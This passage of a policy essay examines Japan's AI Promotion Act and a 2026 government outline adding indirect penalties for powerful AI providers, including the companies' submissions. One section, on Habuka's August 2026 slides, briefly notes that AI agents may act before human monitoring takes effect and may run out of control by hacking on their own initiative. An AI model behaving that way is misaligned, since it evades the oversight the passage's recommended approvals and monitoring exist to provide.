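This is a reasonable answer for harms that are common and limited. If hiring software repeatedly leaks data, officials can study the cases, improve their guidance and punish the companies under the privacy law. But officials cannot wait for a first case of something like an engineered virus. They would have to discover the danger beforehand, probably from the developer's own tests, and the Act gives them no way to obtain those results from a developer that refuses.

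Wang and Yokoyama are therefore right about the Act's main weakness. Japan could correct it without copying the EU AI Act, by requiring a few developers to share information, much like the LDP working group's 2024 draft. This duty would fit Habuka's own account well, because a cycle of checking and improvement depends on reliable information.

Diet members were more immediately worried about deepfake pornography. When a lower house committee approved the bill in April 2025, it attached a nonbinding resolution calling for strict enforcement of existing laws against such material, especially where it used images of children. The resolution also asked the government to consider how to make its measures more effective, which shows that some of the Act's supporters already doubted that existing measures were enough.

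Wang and Yokoyama also worry that a law devoted to promotion could make later regulation harder. The headquarters does have a legal duty to promote AI, and Habuka describes AISI as a body for promotion rather than regulation. But the government's November 2026 outline would add penalties, which suggests that the Act has not prevented a change of direction.

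## The 2026 proposal to add penalties, and what it means for his case

Eighteen months after the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, the government outlined a bill to add penalties to it. The penalties would apply only to providers of powerful AI, and only for defying the government, regardless of what their AI had done. The proposal keeps most of the approach Habuka defended in 2025, but it no longer relies on voluntary cooperation from the companies whose AI could do the most damage.

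### From the first plan to a review of the Act

The first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, stayed close to the Act. The government promised to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time, and it treated AI as central to investment in growth and crisis management. On 19 December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, to expand the plan by the summer with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on the revision.

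The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026. In the plan, the government committed to addressing increasingly complex and serious risks through "responsible agile governance", a phrase the LDP had used in the title of a policy paper two months earlier. Habuka's doctrine was thus part of Japan's main AI programme. One Asia Lawyers Group noted that the government also committed to an "active and continual review" of the system, including the Act.

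METI's version of agile governance had always included sanctions, so the government could adopt the doctrine in July and outline penalties in November without contradicting itself. The penalties do conflict with Habuka's separate case for a law without them.

The review then moved quickly. On 22 October, a new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, put the Act on its agenda. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported that details of stronger AI governance would follow after the new year. A Cabinet Office working group on the legal framework first met on 28 October, and the government had outlined a bill by 27 November.

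The group has seven members, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Habuka is not one of them. George Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chairs the group, and three other members, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, helped write the LDP working group's 2024 draft.

### Why the government reopened the law

The working group gave two reasons related to the technology. It wrote that since the start of 2026, people had become more worried that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They had also become more worried that AI would behave unexpectedly and cause serious harm.

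The third reason was that some businesses had refused to co-operate with government inquiries under Article 16 of the Act. The group did not name the businesses or describe the inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the fullest account of the group's outline of 18 November.

Members had already discussed the weaknesses of Article 16 on 28 October. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some places, and that some disclosure might now need binding law. Another noted that the article covers cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. Another gap was in sector laws, which mostly apply close to the point of use and so leave the development and testing of models without rules.

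### How the penalties would work

The working group classified AI systems by whether they exceed a certain level of capability, and risks by whether they are among a few specific ones. It saw a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable system poses one of those specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with all other cases.

The new rules would cover providers, including foreign companies, whose AI could play a central part in causing grave harm and whose service was used to a certain extent by people in Japan. The group considered exempting specialised systems that are low-risk by design, and it was wary of imposing the same duties on companies that only build another provider's AI into their products. People who use AI would face no new penalties.

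For a provider that does come under the rules, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider takes measures to keep its AI safe. It would have to make the system refuse questions about methods of cyberattack or the production of biological weapons, for example, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家.
2. If serious harm occurs, the provider reports it. Officials can also demand information.
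3. If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, they issue an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. It can also face one for failing to report.

The group called this an "indirect" penalty. Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to attack a hospital's computers. The provider may have breached its safety duty, but the new rules would penalize it only if it then hid the incident or defied an order to fix the system.

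In January 2025, the government decided to leave penalties and improvement orders out of the original bill, as Jiji Press reported at the time. The new outline would add both.

The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about 628,000 dollars, and the maximum prison term for individuals at one year. The working group had set no figures on 18 November, and Jiji mentioned none in its report on the bill, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). These figures are best treated as provisional until the government publishes the bill.

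If the figure of 100 million yen is right, the fine is small. The working group's papers give the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the maximum under American state laws such as California's as 1 million dollars. Japan can fine a company 1 billion yen, ten times as much, for bribing foreign officials. A leading AI developer could easily afford the fine. It might care more about the other powers that Faisal reported, which include on-site inspections and publishing the names of companies that ignore recommendations or orders. The Act left open whether the government could publish names, and an express power would settle that.

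The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet in 2027. It still has to decide how capable a system must be for the rules to apply, and how far to expand the role of AISI, which already evaluates models and would help judge whether safeguards are adequate.

### What the companies wanted

On 11 November the working group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers submitted by Sakana AI and OpenAI, so their positions are not public.

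Anthropic supported binding law most strongly. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in every country, and asked Japan to count reports to the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. In 2025, Habuka had suggested using the Hiroshima reports, which were then to remain voluntary.

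Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a system. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted to limit them to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to all providers, whatever their size or nationality, including those that release their models' weights for anyone to download.

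SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops AI in Japan, was mainly concerned about fairness. It said that if the rules did not reach foreign providers and servers, the cost would fall on the domestic companies that obeyed them. It also asked officials to request only the information they needed and to handle trade secrets carefully.

These positions weaken the argument that penalties would chill development, at least for the largest companies. Anthropic asked for binding rules, and the Japanese developer wanted them to apply equally. Anthropic's support does not prove that the rules would be cheap to follow, because big companies benefit from rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. One member of the working group warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. The group proposed clear criteria, which is a better remedy than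 having no penalties.

### What survives of Habuka's approach

Habuka's strongest claim about the Act was that it left Japan free to change course. The working group's review, which follows from the Act's review clause, supports this claim. The outline of tougher powers came eighteen months after the law, which is fast.

Officials could revise plans and guidelines quickly, but this did not help once companies refused to answer questions, because only the Diet can create a duty backed by a penalty. The earliest it could do so is 2027, about two years after it passed the Act.

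The 2026 proposal leaves regulation by sector almost intact. The group wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate", that the policy of promoting AI need not change, and that existing laws and guidelines should remain the normal response to AI's risks. Much of this agrees with Habuka's view in 2025.

The group also agreed with him that a model's size is a poor test of its danger. The EU and California set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations respectively. A member of the working group observed that developers would need less computing power over time, so Japan should also measure what a model can do.

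The requirement that people in Japan use the service to a certain extent is harder to justify by risk. Suppose one model has five million Japanese users and refuses to discuss pathogens, while another has 2,000 and will help any of them design a pathogen. The second is far more dangerous, but its provider might fall outside the law. The group included the requirement partly for a legal reason, which is that a company needs to be able to tell that Japanese law applies to it. A low threshold for the most dangerous capabilities would meet that concern and still cover the second model.

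Models that anyone can download pose a similar difficulty. The group would be lenient with companies that build on someone else's AI because the original provider should already have made it safe. That reasoning works for a Japanese firm that buys access to a service covered by the new rules, but it may fail for one that downloads a model such as DeepSeek's and runs it on its own servers, because there may be no supervised provider. Members raised the problem of open models whose developer is unknown, but the November outline did not settle it.

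### Where events went against him

The refusals are the clearest evidence against a purely voluntary system. The proposed penalties directly address the "no good deed goes unpunished" problem that Habuka had left unsolved, because they would apply to companies that refuse to report but not to those that answer honestly and follow recommendations.

The refusals weaken his account of Japanese business culture if some of the companies that refused were Japanese. If all of them were foreign, Japanese companies may be as diligent as he said, and the problem is that the most powerful models come from outside Japan. The government could settle this by publishing the companies' nationalities without their names.

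His view that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing law already covers has also lost support. The working group wanted new law for "unknown risks" that current statutes cannot handle, and for familiar harms on an unprecedented scale. For the familiar harms, it accepted his premise that AI amplifies existing risks but rejected his conclusion that no new law is needed. He had expected the AI Basic Plan to address threats such as biological weapons, but the group decided that a plan was not enough.

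Habuka explains the light law partly by foreign trends, but those trends have also changed direction. In 2026 the working group cited the duties that California and the EU place on developers as part of the case for a stronger law.

Habuka discussed one of the new risks before the working group met. In slides dated 17 August 2026 for a government panel on the civil service, he explained why it is hard to control AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal and act through other software. They can finish a task before human monitoring takes effect, and their actions can set off other systems, which makes it hard to trace who is responsible. He added that they might run out of control, for instance by hacking on their own initiative. He cited Singapore's framework as an example of current thinking. It recommends limiting an agent's authority, requiring human approval at certain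 points, monitoring the agent continuously and deploying it gradually.

He was advising on the use of AI in public administration, so the slides do not show whether he supports penalties for companies. They do show that he took unexpected AI behaviour seriously. Habuka also suggested that officials could use AI to analyse accidents, complaints and transactions, and focus inspections on the riskiest businesses. To do this for AI providers, officials would first need reliable accident reports, which the Act cannot compel anyone to supply.

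The bill would still leave the problem of rare disasters partly unsolved. A recommendation followed by an order comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. In October, members discussed emergency orders and immediate penalties for cases involving public safety, but the group chose indirect penalties in its November outline. The safety duty would at least apply from the start, and AISI might find a weakness before an attacker did. To do so, AISI needs access to models early enough to test them, ideally before release, but Google opposed duties at that stage.

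### How open was the review?

Habuka had wanted a process that was more open than the 2025 study group's and drew on many fields. By that standard the 2026 review began badly. The government gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, according to *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) by the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation. The association asked for about a month, roughly as long as the public had to comment on the interim report, and said it had made the same complaint about the earlier guidelines under Article 13.

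According to IT之家, Kyodo reported on 11 November that the working group on the Act also met in private. The group produced its outline three weeks after its first meeting, and members considered the outline by circulating papers instead of meeting. The seven members hold posts in law, computer science and business. None represents consumers, and none holds a post in biosecurity, although biological weapons are among the main reasons for the bill.

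The Cabinet Office did publish a summary of the first meeting, without attributing remarks to members, along with the draft proposals and four of the six companies' papers. That was more than another expert group disclosed while revising the list of risks in the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. That group's secretariat withheld its explanatory papers for all three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026).

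Habuka's advice also supports some secrecy, since he wanted officials to limit who could see companies' sensitive information. That may justify withholding part of what OpenAI and Sakana AI submitted, but it hardly justifies a comment period of less than a week. The government still has time to hold a longer one before it sends the bill to the Diet.
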